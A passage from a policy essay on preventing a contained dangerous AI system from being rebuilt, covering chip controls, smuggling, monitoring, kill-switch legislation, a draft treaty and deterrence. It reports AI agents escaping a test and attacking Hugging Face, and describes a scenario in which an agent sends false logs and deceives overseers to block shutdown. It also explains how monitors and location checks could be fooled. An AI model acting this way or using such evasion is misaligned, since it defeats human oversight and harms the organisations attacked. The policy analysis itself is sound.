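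Suppose a government bans anyone outside registered data centres from having more than 16 H100s, an Nvidia chip that analysts also use as a unit of computing power. A training run that took three months on 10,000 H100s would take about 156 years on 16, even if the small cluster worked just as efficiently. But the limit might barely hinder someone restarting a surviving copy, because 16 H100s have 1.28 TB of fast memory between them, enough for the roughly 1 TB of weights in a top open model. The restarted system would run far fewer agents at once than it could in a data centre, which would limit the harm its owner could do.

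### From the factory to the buyer

Chips are easiest to control where companies make them. A few plants produce virtually all high-end AI chips, and they rely on a handful of suppliers for high-bandwidth memory and for the machines that print the finest circuits. Barnett and colleagues see no technological obstacle to spotting new plants under construction or confirming that an existing one has shut down. Inspecting working plants and restricting their equipment would take more effort. Controlling production would become much harder if it spread to more countries, or if someone found a way to make AI chips without a huge factory. Barnett thinks such a method is unlikely soon, because new manufacturing processes have taken decades to mature.

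China is building its own supply chain, but it is still small. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and that this figure could fall to around 1% by 2028 without foreign memory. Epoch AI expects that Huawei's output would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of usable memory in 2028.

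A small share of the hardware can still be enough for a rebuild. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. But Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates Horinger's capacity at 81,000 H100-equivalents, which is well within Barnett's range for training a frontier model.

Chinese companies already run models on these chips. DeepSeek says Huawei's Ascend 950 chips handle substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model, TechNode reported in December 2026. There is less public evidence that Chinese companies train models on them. Hugging Face's *AI hardware choices are highly variable and sparsely disclosed* found that only one notable developer, Zhipu AI, disclosed using Huawei's chips in its training documents, although many reports say DeepSeek uses them too. The Chinese company Meituan claims to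 have trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips, one of several claims Cunningham examines in *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims*. If even some of these reports are right, American export controls could slow a Chinese rebuild but not prevent it, and China would have to police its own chips.

Barnett and colleagues also describe a worldwide halt to the production of new AI chips, which rival states could verify fairly easily. They think a halt might delay dangerous AI by decades, but only if nobody has yet built enough chips to create it. That condition no longer holds after a containment, because the chips that trained the system already exist. A halt would then mainly stop rebuilders from replacing worn-out chips.

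### Finding the chips already sold

Most AI chips would be easy to find. According to Epoch AI, 72% of AI computing power sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. Five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world total at the end of 2025. Manufacturers and distributors could trace most of the rest from their sales records.

Smuggled chips do not appear in those records. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into the country by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. That would be roughly a third of China's computing power and 3% of the world's.

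Epoch AI reached this figure by combining two estimates, one of chips that vanished from legitimate supply chains and one of chips on sale in China. Publicly alleged cases alone add up to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. The total depends heavily on how much smuggling goes unnoticed. Epoch AI assumed, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, that investigators and journalists detect about a quarter of all smuggling.

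In the largest case, US prosecutors allege that employees of the server maker Supermicro diverted $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips through a front company. In another, Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia later catalogued only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Chinese customs recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysian customs recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

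Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee on 3 December 2026 that he believed smuggling was happening, according to *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026). He maintained that Nvidia had complied with the rules. *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* (Gioino, 2026) reports that a Republican senator has demanded letters that would show what the Commerce Department told Nvidia about Megaspeed.

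Insiders may be the best source of information on chips that no longer appear in records. In May 2026 the Senate unanimously passed a bill to reward people who report illegal exports (Sen. Mark Warner's office, *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China*, 2026).

Even a very good search would leave enough chips to run a copy. Epoch AI's figures imply that the world had about 22 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. If inspectors found 99% of them, 220,000 would still be missing. A government that held all of those could do a very large training run. If thousands of owners held a few each, none could easily retrain the system alone, but the missing chips would be enough for 13,750 clusters of 16, each able to run a leading model.

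### Registered data centres and location checks

Once authorities have found the chips, Barnett and colleagues propose moving every cluster above a certain size into monitored data centres, a step they rate as needing significant work. Large sites are hard to hide. Epoch AI used satellite images to judge when each building at Horinger began operating, from signs such as spinning cooling fans and parked cars. The site uses about 170 megawatts, or 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. At that rate, a cluster of 16 H100-equivalents would need about 34 kilowatts, less than many fast chargers for electric cars, and would not be noticeable in satellite images.

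Barnett suggests selling fewer chips to small buyers and encouraging them to rent computing power from cloud companies instead. This would keep chips in a few large buildings, but a thief with stolen weights could also rent, so cloud companies would need to verify their customers' identities. Barnett and colleagues recommend these checks to stop a rogue AI from renting chips for itself.

Location checks could show whether a chip has left its approved site. In one design, a trusted server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a built-in secret key, and the server times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most about 1,000 kilometres from the server. The owner can make the chip seem further away by delaying the reply, but cannot make it seem closer unless someone has extracted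 the key and used it nearer the server.

Barnett and colleagues gave hardware location tracking their lowest readiness grade in 2025. Developers have since made some progress, and *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026) mentions a demonstration of delay-based checks on H100s. Barnett wants new chips to stop working unless they can prove where they are, because a check that the owner can turn off is of little use. Such a rule would not affect most of the chips that smugglers have already delivered.

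The US Congress is considering a weaker requirement, the Chip Security Act, as part of its annual defence bill. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) says the act would accept inspections, statements from companies or location signals. The Semiconductor Industry Association called its tracking rules "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who supports the bill, said representatives of Nvidia, a member of the association, had told him privately that the company could do the tracking. Nvidia already offers customers a chip-monitoring tool, Fleet Intelligence, which could indicate what country their chips are in, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026).

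Inspections need no new technology, but Rehman (2026) points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the bill provides only for "periodic" inspections, so an owner who knew the date could move chips beforehand. Surprise inspections would help at known sites but would do little about an unregistered cluster, unless an informant or a suspicious purchase led inspectors to it.

### Telling training from other work

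Most work in a registered data centre would be legitimate, so inspectors need to recognise forbidden training, preferably without reading the owner's data. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) distinguished training from other work using nine readings that Nvidia chips already provide, including power draw, temperature and memory use. Training produces a distinctive pattern partly because the chip must calculate how to adjust the weights, which takes about twice as much calculation as producing an answer. Across 1,404 runs on nine types of chip, their classifier was right 98.2% of the time.

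Rahman and Tajdari then tried to fool it by mixing training with inference, slowing the chips down or imitating cryptocurrency mining. They tested 20 families of disguise, each on a classifier that had not seen that family. The best classifier caught at least 90% of the training in 15 of the families, but accuracy on the hardest cases was 43% to 87%. The tests used no more than eight chips at a time.

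The classifier also wrongly flagged about 3% of harmless runs. If one job in a thousand were forbidden training, inspectors would get about 31 false alarms for each real one, so an alarm could justify an investigation but not prove a violation. Inspectors could raise the threshold to get fewer false alarms, but they might then miss more forbidden training. The method also assumes that whoever is using the chips cannot falsify the readings. A cloud customer usually can't, but a company or government that owns the chips could, unless the hardware prevents it. Barnett and colleagues gave hardware that would prevent this their lowest readiness grade as well.

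Governments could also slow the connections between groups of chips so that the groups cannot exchange enough data to train a large model together. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, a forum post, guesses that any one of several quick measures would make training infeasible with current methods, and that finding a way around them would take at least a year unless AI sped up the research. Governments could use that year to develop more secure chips. If they trusted none of these methods, Barnett notes, they could switch the chips off and let rivals' inspectors confirm it. That would be convincing, but it would also end all the chips' useful work.

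### Training across scattered sites

Limits on cluster size assume that training needs many chips in one place. *Agora* (2026) explains why it usually does. Groups of chips work on different data, then exchange their results after every step to keep their copies of the model identical. Ordinary internet connections are too slow for this.

Newer methods let each group train alone for many steps before it exchanges anything, which reduces communication a thousandfold or more, according to *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025). The paper distinguishes the use of these methods in distributed training, where a developer connects several of its own clusters, from their use in decentralised training, where many volunteers contribute chips.

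Results from training models over the internet are improving, though not evenly. *Covenant-72B* (2026) describes a model with 72 billion parameters trained over ordinary internet connections, using chips from anyone who wanted to take part. The model performed about as well as some conventionally trained models of similar size, although differences in data and training methods make the comparison imprecise. INTELLECT-1, an earlier globally trained model that the paper cites, had 10 billion parameters.

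*Cross-Facility LLM Pre-training on HPC* (2026) reported less success training a small model across three supercomputers. Communication added only 6% to the work when the sites exchanged results every 1,000 steps, but the model's perplexity, which measures how badly it predicts text, was 34.7, versus 28.2 for a model trained at one site. In November, *SPICE* (2026) reported that sending less data to more partners gave better results than sending more data to fewer, and limited the loss of quality as the number of copies grew.

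Nobody has publicly trained a frontier model this way, so cost estimates come from simulation. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) extrapolates from published experiments to much larger networks. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), which covers the paper, a developer could exceed 10^26 operations, the highest training threshold in current regulation, with less than $4 billion of hardware in clusters too small to require registration. A state or a very large company could pay that, but it is far beyond the means of any criminal gang or campaign group.

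Rahman's work has already changed one proposed limit. MIRI's draft treaty required owners to register clusters with more computing power than 16 H100s. An older Nvidia chip, the A100, has the same 80 gigabytes of memory as an H100 but only about a third of its computing power, so an evader could have put 50 of them in an unregistered cluster with about 4,000 gigabytes of memory. MIRI then added a memory limit of 1,280 gigabytes, which allows only 16 A100s. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) estimates that with this limit, secret frontier training would cost nearly twice as much and need five times as many sites.

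An evader's main obstacle may be keeping so many sites secret. MIRI expects such a network to need tens of thousands of them, with technicians visiting each one. If each of 20,000 sites had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being reported, there would be an 86% chance of at least one report. The owner could claim that the reported site was working alone, so inspectors would still have to trace its connections. Barnett suggests that internet providers could look for suspicious data transfers, though a skilled evader might disguise them.

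The memory limit does not stop someone from running a surviving copy, since a 1 TB model fits within it. Lowering the limit would mean registering many more owners and might not help for long. The compression that Brown and colleagues consider achievable could shrink such a model to fit on one H100, though nobody has shown how well a frontier model would work when compressed that far.

### After the dangerous model exists

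Barnett and colleagues divide the capabilities authorities need into restricting training, inference and post-training. Post-training is further training of a finished model, for instance to make it better at hacking. Someone trying to rebuild the contained system might use it to raise a legal open model to that system's level, and it can require very little hardware. The s1 experiment improved an open model's maths with just 26 minutes of training on 16 H100s.

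Restricting training is still the most useful of the three if no copy of the dangerous model exists, but if someone has a copy, authorities also have to restrict inference. The table gives Barnett and colleagues' 2025 readiness grades and a rough judgement of how much each measure would help against each route.

| Measure | Readiness | Fresh training | Running a copy | Post-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
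| Tracking chip shipments | High | Much | Little | Little |
| Gathering chips in registered data centres | Medium | Much | Some | Some |
| Inspecting data centres | High | Much | Some | Some |
| Monitoring work through secure chips | Low | Much | Some, if it can identify the model | Some |
| Chips that can only run models | Medium | Much, once they replace ordinary ones | None | Much, once they replace ordinary ones |
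| Monitoring consumer hardware | Low | Little | Much | Much |
| Models that run only on particular hardware | Low | None | Much, if the developer adds the lock before a leak | Some |

When inference is the danger, inspectors need to know which model is running, not just whether the chips are being used for training or inference. MIRI's summary describes two methods. In the first, inspectors repeat a sample of the work on their own machines, using the same software, and check that the answers match exactly. In the second, a device on every cable into and out of a data centre records the traffic. Inspectors get only a fingerprint of it, which they can later compare with the owner's records. Both methods could make it risky to run a forbidden model in a registered data centre, but a rebuilder with 16 chips in a warehouse would never submit them to either check.

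A copy that had spread to home computers would be even harder to stop, and Barnett and colleagues are not sure that stopping it is technically possible. They list options for further research, including shutting down parts of the electricity grid and using electromagnetic pulses to disable electronics over a wide area. Either could do enormous harm.

### How governments could lose control of chips

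Barnett describes three ways hardware control could fail. Governments might lose track of existing chips, lose track of new production, or find they cannot trust the monitoring. He considers the first two difficult to reverse, because chips that have spread among thousands of owners are hard to recover. Monitoring is easier to fix, since governments can switch to more intrusive checks.

These failures make one another worse. Untracked chips are more useful to an evader when training works well across scattered sites, and the evader needs fewer of them as training methods improve. At Epoch AI's best guess of a tenfold improvement each year, a run that needs 10,000 chips today would need about 10 in three years. *Is a pause enforceable?* suggests that every policy may have a breakdown point, a size of training run below which authorities can no longer enforce it. The run needed to rebuild a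 known system shrinks toward that size every year.

Legal sales also spread chips. Barnett notes that the number of chips in smaller countries is growing quickly, and cites a May 2026 Reuters report that the United States had cleared ten Chinese companies to buy Nvidia's H200 chips. Nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, so he wants governments to start tracking them before deciding whether to restrain AI.

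### Surveillance, cost and ordinary users

Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues that the location-check features the bill would require in chips could compromise the systems that rely on them. The Center for AI Safety, which supports the bill, replies that timing signals protect privacy and do not enable government surveillance. This reply is reasonable for chips that only report their approximate location, but it is weaker for Barnett's proposal, because an attacker who could interfere with the checks might be able to switch off a hospital's or an army's chips.

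Monitoring what chips do is more intrusive than checking where they are, but it need not expose the work itself. Rahman and Tajdari's readings do not include the owner's code, data or weights. Collecting these readings does not measurably slow the chips, whereas a more detailed method cited by Rahman and Tajdari made work take 13 to 54 times as long.

The chip industry worries partly about losing sales, since buyers who dislike American controls could turn to Chinese suppliers. Huawei makes too few chips to replace Nvidia soon, but controls might encourage investment in its supply chain. The Center for AI Safety argues that location checks would help exporters, because officials could approve more sales if they could tell where the chips went. The greatest harm would come if monitoring failed and governments had to switch chips off, because people and businesses would lose services they depend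 on.

Most people would not notice a limit of 16 H100s. Someone would need more than 40 of Nvidia's RTX 5090 gaming cards to exceed the memory limit. People who use AI through a website need no chips of their own, and Barnett's plan would let them keep using existing models that are not catastrophically dangerous. But a university laboratory with three standard eight-chip servers would have to register them, and might reasonably worry about delays and about who would see its research.

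These reassurances hold only while the dangerous model is not publicly available. If anyone could download it, authorities might have to monitor clusters of a few chips and perhaps gaming computers as well. Barnett and colleagues accept that their measures would greatly expand governments' authority over AI, but argue that controlling a dangerous system after its release would be far more invasive and might not work. People who would object to inspections of their home computers therefore have a reason to accept the monitoring of large data centres.

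## Laws, treaties and enforcement

Chip registers, inspections and limits on research all require someone with the authority to impose them and keep them in place after the emergency has passed. A developer that shuts down its own system can later restart it, so lasting containment depends on who else can forbid the system's return, and for how long.

### National powers

The US Congress has not passed a law specifically to prevent a dangerous AI system from being rebuilt after containment. Presidents have general emergency powers, mostly aimed at foreign threats. A declared national emergency lapses after a year unless the sitting president renews it, though renewals can continue for decades, as they have for the emergency over Iran that began in 1979. The government can also act without a special law, as it did when it suspended access to Anthropic's most capable models in June 2026, but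 it lifted those controls within weeks.

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a company to take proportionate action, up to shutting down its AI system, after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. Covered incidents include unintended conduct that kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million of damage, and interference with an instruction to shut down. They also include any "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. The company could ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours and go to a federal appeals court within 60 days, but asking for reconsideration would not suspend the order. Defying the order could cost the company up to $20 million a day.

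The company would also have to preserve the model's weights, and the department would check this by audit or inspection. Investigators need the weights, but the bill sets no date for deleting them, so the quickest way to rebuild the system would remain available.

Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the bill on 23 July. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic* (2026) reported in late November that the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ends in January, after which he would have to reintroduce it. The chief executive of Hugging Face, which the escaped agents had attacked, called for mandatory public reporting of such attacks but did not endorse the bill, according to The New York Sun's *Head of Company Hit by Rogue AI Model Backs Consequences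 for Attacks*.

Under the European Union's AI Act, the European Commission can already require the provider of a general-purpose model to reduce a serious systemic risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Since August 2026 it has been able to fine a provider that refuses up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The act largely exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, as well as systems used only for military or national-security purposes.

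China's main rules for generative AI are interim measures from 2023. They apply to services offered to the public in China, and regulators can suspend a service after a serious or uncorrected violation. Chinese officials can also act quickly under other laws. In July 2021, days after the ride-hailing company Didi listed its shares in New York, the internet regulator ordered app stores to remove its app. The app stayed out of the stores for about 18 months, but people who had already installed it could keep using it.

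| | US bill | EU AI Act | China's 2023 measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gives the order | Secretary of Homeland Security | European Commission | Internet regulator and other agencies |
| What has to happen first | A covered incident | A breach of duties, or serious concern about systemic risk | A serious or uncorrected violation |
| Strongest measure | Shutdown | Recall | Suspension of the service |
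| Models used only inside the company | Not covered | Mostly exempt | Exempt |
| Ban on retraining | None | None | None |
| Time limit on an order | None stated | None stated | None stated |

All three are mainly rules for products. In *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI* (2026), Amos Toh of the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, argues that safeguards must also address risky uses of advanced models behind closed doors. The Hugging Face incident involved such a use. Broadband Breakfast points out that it began inside a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released, whereas the American bill excludes incidents during "structured testing". Lawyers could argue that the test ended when the agents reached the internet, but the bill does not settle this.

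A rebuild could escape the American bill more easily than the original system could. The bill covers only companies that earned at least $500 million from a system in the previous calendar year, so a newcomer's rebuilt version would be exempt at release. It also covers only systems whose training would cost more than $100 million in computing. If methods and chips improve at the rates in Epoch AI's best estimates, a $500 million training run would cost less than that limit in about seven months. A gang running a stolen copy would probably never meet the revenue test. The department would have to update these definitions every year and could widen them, but until it widened them, the law would apply mainly to the company that had already shut down its system.

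### When an order fails in execution

*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a Brown University report by Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), concludes that if the US government decided tomorrow to stop an escaped AI system by cutting its electricity, neither federal nor state officials could do so swiftly within the law.

Cutting the power is the last of the six responses described, and each can fail. The system may hide its activity from the people monitoring it, or hold passwords that nobody knows to revoke. The developer can shut down the model but not copies running on other people's machines. The data centre's operator may refuse to switch off the building or be impossible to reach. Disconnecting it from the internet requires the cooperation of many private companies, and one missed connection would defeat the attempt. If the authorities cut the electricity, backup power may keep the machines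 running, as it did in two recent events when data centres lost their connection to the grid.

In the report's main example, a mid-sized firm licenses a model's weights, trains the model further for commercial hacking and runs it on rented machines. The agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals, and sends the firm false logs. The original developer has no control over this version. Colgan and colleagues point out that a capable system would try to cause several failures at once, for instance by deceiving the people who would otherwise order a shutdown.

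Some think a court order is the realistic way to compel a shutdown, and that cutting the power is a weak fallback. A court can issue a permanent injunction, which would help keep a system contained. But an injunction binds only the people it names, their employees and anyone who knowingly helps them, so it does not stop an unrelated developer from training a similar system.

Colgan and colleagues also criticise current proposals for focusing on who should decide to stop a system and neglecting how to stop it. The American bill would partly address this by requiring companies to maintain a working means of shutdown and letting officials verify its use. Even a perfect shutdown would only be the first step, because cutting the power does not erase any stored data. The report does not cover agents that can quickly move elsewhere. Some sites able to run a copy will also be in countries where an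 American order has no force.

### A draft international agreement

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty that would cover those countries. They work at MIRI, which wants governments to halt progress towards superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds people at all mental tasks. The treaty would have no end date, but governments might lift its restrictions once researchers had a years-long record of success in making AI systems safe.

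The United States and China would lead the coalition through an Executive Council, which could later admit other members. A technical body would run inspections and adjust the limits, subject to either country's veto. Its director could tighten a limit at once in an emergency, but the change would expire after 30 days without the council's approval.

The treaty limits training by the number of calculations it uses:

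- Above 10^24 operations, training is forbidden. DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, took about three times that much.
- Between 10^22 and 10^24, a developer must submit its code and data beforehand. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve, and the developer may use only methods on an approved list.
- Below 10^22, anyone may train a model without asking.
- Further training of models that existed before the treaty is forbidden above 10^23 operations.

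Anyone who exceeds the limits without permission is presumed to be building superintelligence, so inspectors would not have to prove the developer's intent. This would help against a rebuilder who claimed to be doing medical research.

Each country would have 120 days to move every cluster with more computing power or memory than 16 H100s into declared facilities, where inspectors would monitor its use. If inspectors could not tell what the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off. The limit on clusters matches the limits on training. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would need about a week to reach 10^22 operations and two years to reach 10^24. On the same assumptions, 10,000 H100s would reach 10^24 in about 28 hours, so inspectors would have to watch a large site continuously.

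The treaty would also ban or control research on better AI chips and research that would make general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train. Governments could not fund, host, teach or publish prohibited research. Inspectors would check compliance by interviewing researchers, tracking their employment and placing auditors in high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ around 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier development. Whistleblowers and their families would receive asylum, and contracts that forbid whistleblowing would be void.

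A government that suspects a secret site can ask for a challenge inspection. The host country must then give access within 24 hours. But the Executive Council has to approve the inspection by consensus, so the United States and China could each block an inspection of its own territory. The draft partly makes up for this by letting both countries use their own intelligence services and requiring the technical body to share with them everything it learns.

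A country accused of a violation has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. The council can then demand more monitoring, make the country give up chips, or call for sanctions. As a last resort, the treaty authorises "Protective Actions", including cyberattacks on AI projects, seizure of chips and military strikes on data centres. A country that takes such action must publish its reasons and the conditions under which it will stop, and may not use the action as a pretext for taking territory or overthrowing a government. The other members agree not to retaliate.

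Under the agreement proposed by Scher and colleagues, a country may leave after 12 months' notice, but it must first surrender or disable its large clusters and chipmaking equipment. It could still be attacked if it later tried to build superintelligence. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that such terms are hard to enforce, since North Korea left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and kept building weapons despite sanctions. They suggest, as one option, that American and Chinese officials could install switches to permanently disable each other's clusters.

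### What the draft would do about a rebuild

Scher and colleagues wrote the treaty for a world where nobody has yet trained a catastrophic model. Once someone has, governments would also have to control inference, which Scher and colleagues warn might become impossible to verify.

| Provision | If no copy survives | If a copy survives |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on large training runs | Much | Little |
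| Approval of medium-sized runs | Some, especially against distillation | Little |
| Declared sites for large clusters | Much | Some, by limiting how widely the copy could run |
| Limits on research | Much over time, by keeping retraining expensive | Little |
| Whistleblowers and challenge inspections | Some | Some, if an informant knows where the copy is |
| Protective Actions | Some, against large sites | Little, unless somebody finds the copy |

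Once a dangerous system has existed, the training limits are too loose, because someone could distill it by training another model on its saved outputs without reaching them. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token. Training an open model with 32 billion parameters on 6.4 billion tokens of the system's outputs would therefore take about 1.2 × 10^21 operations, an eighth of the amount that a developer has to report. Training it on 150 billion tokens would require approval. The technical body could lower the limits after an incident, but the draft would also need to add a ban on possessing the contained model's weights or training on its outputs.

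The authors accept a similar gap for existing models. They counted between 50 and 100 models above the 10^24 limit in mid-2025, many with open weights, and concluded that governments could prevent large modifications to these models but not their use.

### Monitoring Iraq after 1991

Iraq is the closest precedent for stopping a dismantled programme from returning. After the 1991 Gulf War, the United Nations Security Council required Iraq to give up its chemical and biological weapons, its longer-range missiles and its nuclear weapons programme. The IAEA and a special commission, UNSCOM, were to destroy what existed and then monitor Iraqi industry to prevent the government from restarting the programmes.

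The inspectors had exceptional access. They flew over Iraq in helicopters and received pictures from American U-2 aircraft. They could visit sites without notice, and they installed cameras and put tags on equipment with both civilian and military uses. From 1996, countries selling such equipment to Iraq had to report the sales.

UNSCOM supervised the destruction of more than 38,000 chemical munitions, filled and unfilled, and 690 tonnes of chemical agents. The IAEA dismantled the nuclear programme and by 1998 saw no sign that Iraq could still produce material for a bomb. But Iraq concealed its biological weapons programme for four years, even though inspectors had visited its main plant, Al Hakam, which officials passed off as an animal-feed factory. Iraq admitted the full extent of the programme only in August 1995, after the defection of Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, who had run the weapons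 programmes.

By then, most of the banned weapons no longer existed. Iraq had secretly destroyed many of them in 1991, without inspectors or adequate records, so it could not prove that they were gone. Inspectors left in December 1998, just before American and British air strikes, and did not return until November 2002. They found no active programmes, but the United States and its allies invaded the following March. The Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched the country afterwards, reported in 2004 that Iraq had destroyed its chemical stockpile in 1991 and had not restarted its nuclear programme, although Saddam had hoped to revive some of his weapons programmes once sanctions ended.

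Monitoring and sanctions together probably kept Iraq from rebuilding its weapons programmes for twelve years, but they did not convince the governments that most needed to be convinced of this. Scher and colleagues cite the 1998 bombing of Iraq as a precedent for Protective Actions. The 2003 invasion is a warning about the power to take such actions, because governments can use force over weapons that no longer exist. A developer that hurriedly deleted a dangerous model without witnesses would be in Iraq's position, unable to prove that it had complied.

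Inspecting AI would be harder in most respects than inspecting Iraq's weapons programs was. A copy of a model fits on a drive, so it is easier to hide than the factories and imported equipment that weapons production needs. Iraq had also just lost a war, and the sanctions that pressed it to comply contributed to severe hardship for its people. Neither the United States nor China would accept inspectors on those terms.

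### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

Governments that reject inspections might still decide not to rebuild a dangerous AI system if they expected rivals to sabotage the work. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, calls this idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear mutual assured destruction. If one state tried to gain decisive power through AI, its rivals would sabotage the attempt. They could begin with spying and covert cyberattacks on training runs, then attack power supplies, and finally bomb data centres. The paper argues that the great powers are already in this situation, because large data centres are easy to find and hard to defend. It recommends that governments make this deterrence more stable by agreeing what would provoke an attack and by building data centres away from cities.

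Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney reply in *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025) that the nuclear comparison is weak. A missile launch is unmistakable, but a government could easily misjudge how close a rival's AI project is to success, and could not be sure that sabotage would stop the project for long. David Abecassis, who co-wrote the MIRI treaty, argues in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that deterrence would need clearer and earlier red lines. Bombing a data centre in a nuclear-armed country could also start a war.

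Containing a dangerous system would remove some of the ambiguity about what justifies sabotage, because governments could name that system and declare that they would treat any attempt to retrain it as grounds for sabotage. This might deter a state that needed a huge data centre to retrain it. It would do little to stop someone from restarting a copy, because there would be no obvious target. A state that suspected its rivals of keeping copies might also want one for protection. Threats against data centres would also do little to deter a criminal gang using rented machines or the few people who would welcome the destruction the system could cause.

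### Who should hold the switch

Some people in AI safety have argued that whoever builds advanced AI first should have the power to stop dangerous AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, wrote in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that even a developer with a safe system would have only a short time before a careless developer caught up. He argued that the careful developer would therefore need its AI to perform a "pivotal act" that prevented anyone else from building a deadly system. His example was an AI that burned all the world's GPUs, the chips used to train AI, though he described this as a stand-in for something more acceptable.

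Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, opposes plans for a company to disable everyone else's computers in *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022). He argues that a company with such a plan threatens everyone else, which gives rivals a reason to race and governments a reason to distrust it. Its staff would also find it harder to trust one another, since they might disagree about when to use that power. He thinks it is a mistake to assume that one actor has to save the world alone. He suggests that a company could instead show the public and the authorities why a technology is dangerous, and leave enforcement to institutions with a legitimate right to use force.

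Yudkowsky would answer that governments may not act in time. That was a serious objection in 2022 and still is, but he has since campaigned for governments to agree to a halt, and the MIRI treaty would give states, not companies, the power to destroy data centres.

Critch's argument is more persuasive about who should decide whether a system is restarted than about who should stop it. An AI agent can do a lot of harm in an hour, and a company can stop it faster than a ministry can. According to Axios, OpenAI is aiming for "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues", which would not require staff to act. It makes sense to let companies stop their systems without asking anyone, but to require a public body's permission to restart one after a serious incident. In July OpenAI restarted its test too soon, and agents escaped again. A regulator might have made the same mistake, but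 it would not have been under pressure to finish a product.

### Whether political will would last

An incident can bring a proposal forward quickly. Rozen (2026), in *AI ‘kill switch’ bill floated by US House lawmakers*, reported the announcement of the American bill only days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. The sponsors seem to have had the bill ready, since the draft text is dated 13 July, eight days before the disclosure. Four months later, the bill had not left committee.

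*Will there be warning shots?*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that people should not count on a disaster to change their minds. It argues that a superintelligent system would not make a clumsy mistake and leave people time to respond, so any disaster they survived would come from a weaker system. People might then draw the wrong lesson. If a terrorist used AI to create a biological weapon, for example, AI companies could say that the danger was bad people having AI, and that the companies needed to hurry to build an AI that could defend against pandemics. If the terrorist had tricked the AI into helping, companies could say that the AI should have been clever enough to notice.

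A successful containment could similarly mislead officials into thinking they could stop the next system, which could be more capable and would be built by people who knew how the first had failed.

Yudkowsky and Soares note that as of August 2025 governments had not banned the riskiest virus research, even though the COVID-19 pandemic may have begun with a laboratory leak. Scientists still disagree about its origin, but the possibility alone might have prompted a ban. They acknowledge that the United States was moving to stop funding such research. Their other example is the American response to the attacks of 11 September 2001. The United States overthrew the government of Iraq, which was largely unrelated to the attacks, because some officials had already wanted to. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that a warning helps those who have prepared a response beforehand, and the early draft of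 the American bill fits this conclusion.

The history of nuclear power suggests that political will can last when the law makes it hard to reverse course. Italians voted against nuclear power in a 1987 referendum, the year after Chernobyl, and Italy closed its last reactors in 1990. When a government tried to bring it back, voters rejected it again in 2011. After the 2011 Fukushima accident, Japan went almost two years without a running reactor, but it had to import expensive fuel instead and began restarting reactors in 2015. Italy could buy electricity from its neighbours, which made its ban easier to keep. An AI shutdown would also be easier to maintain if people had a safe substitute, and if ending the shutdown required a new law instead of an official's signature.

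### Concentrated power and countries that stay outside

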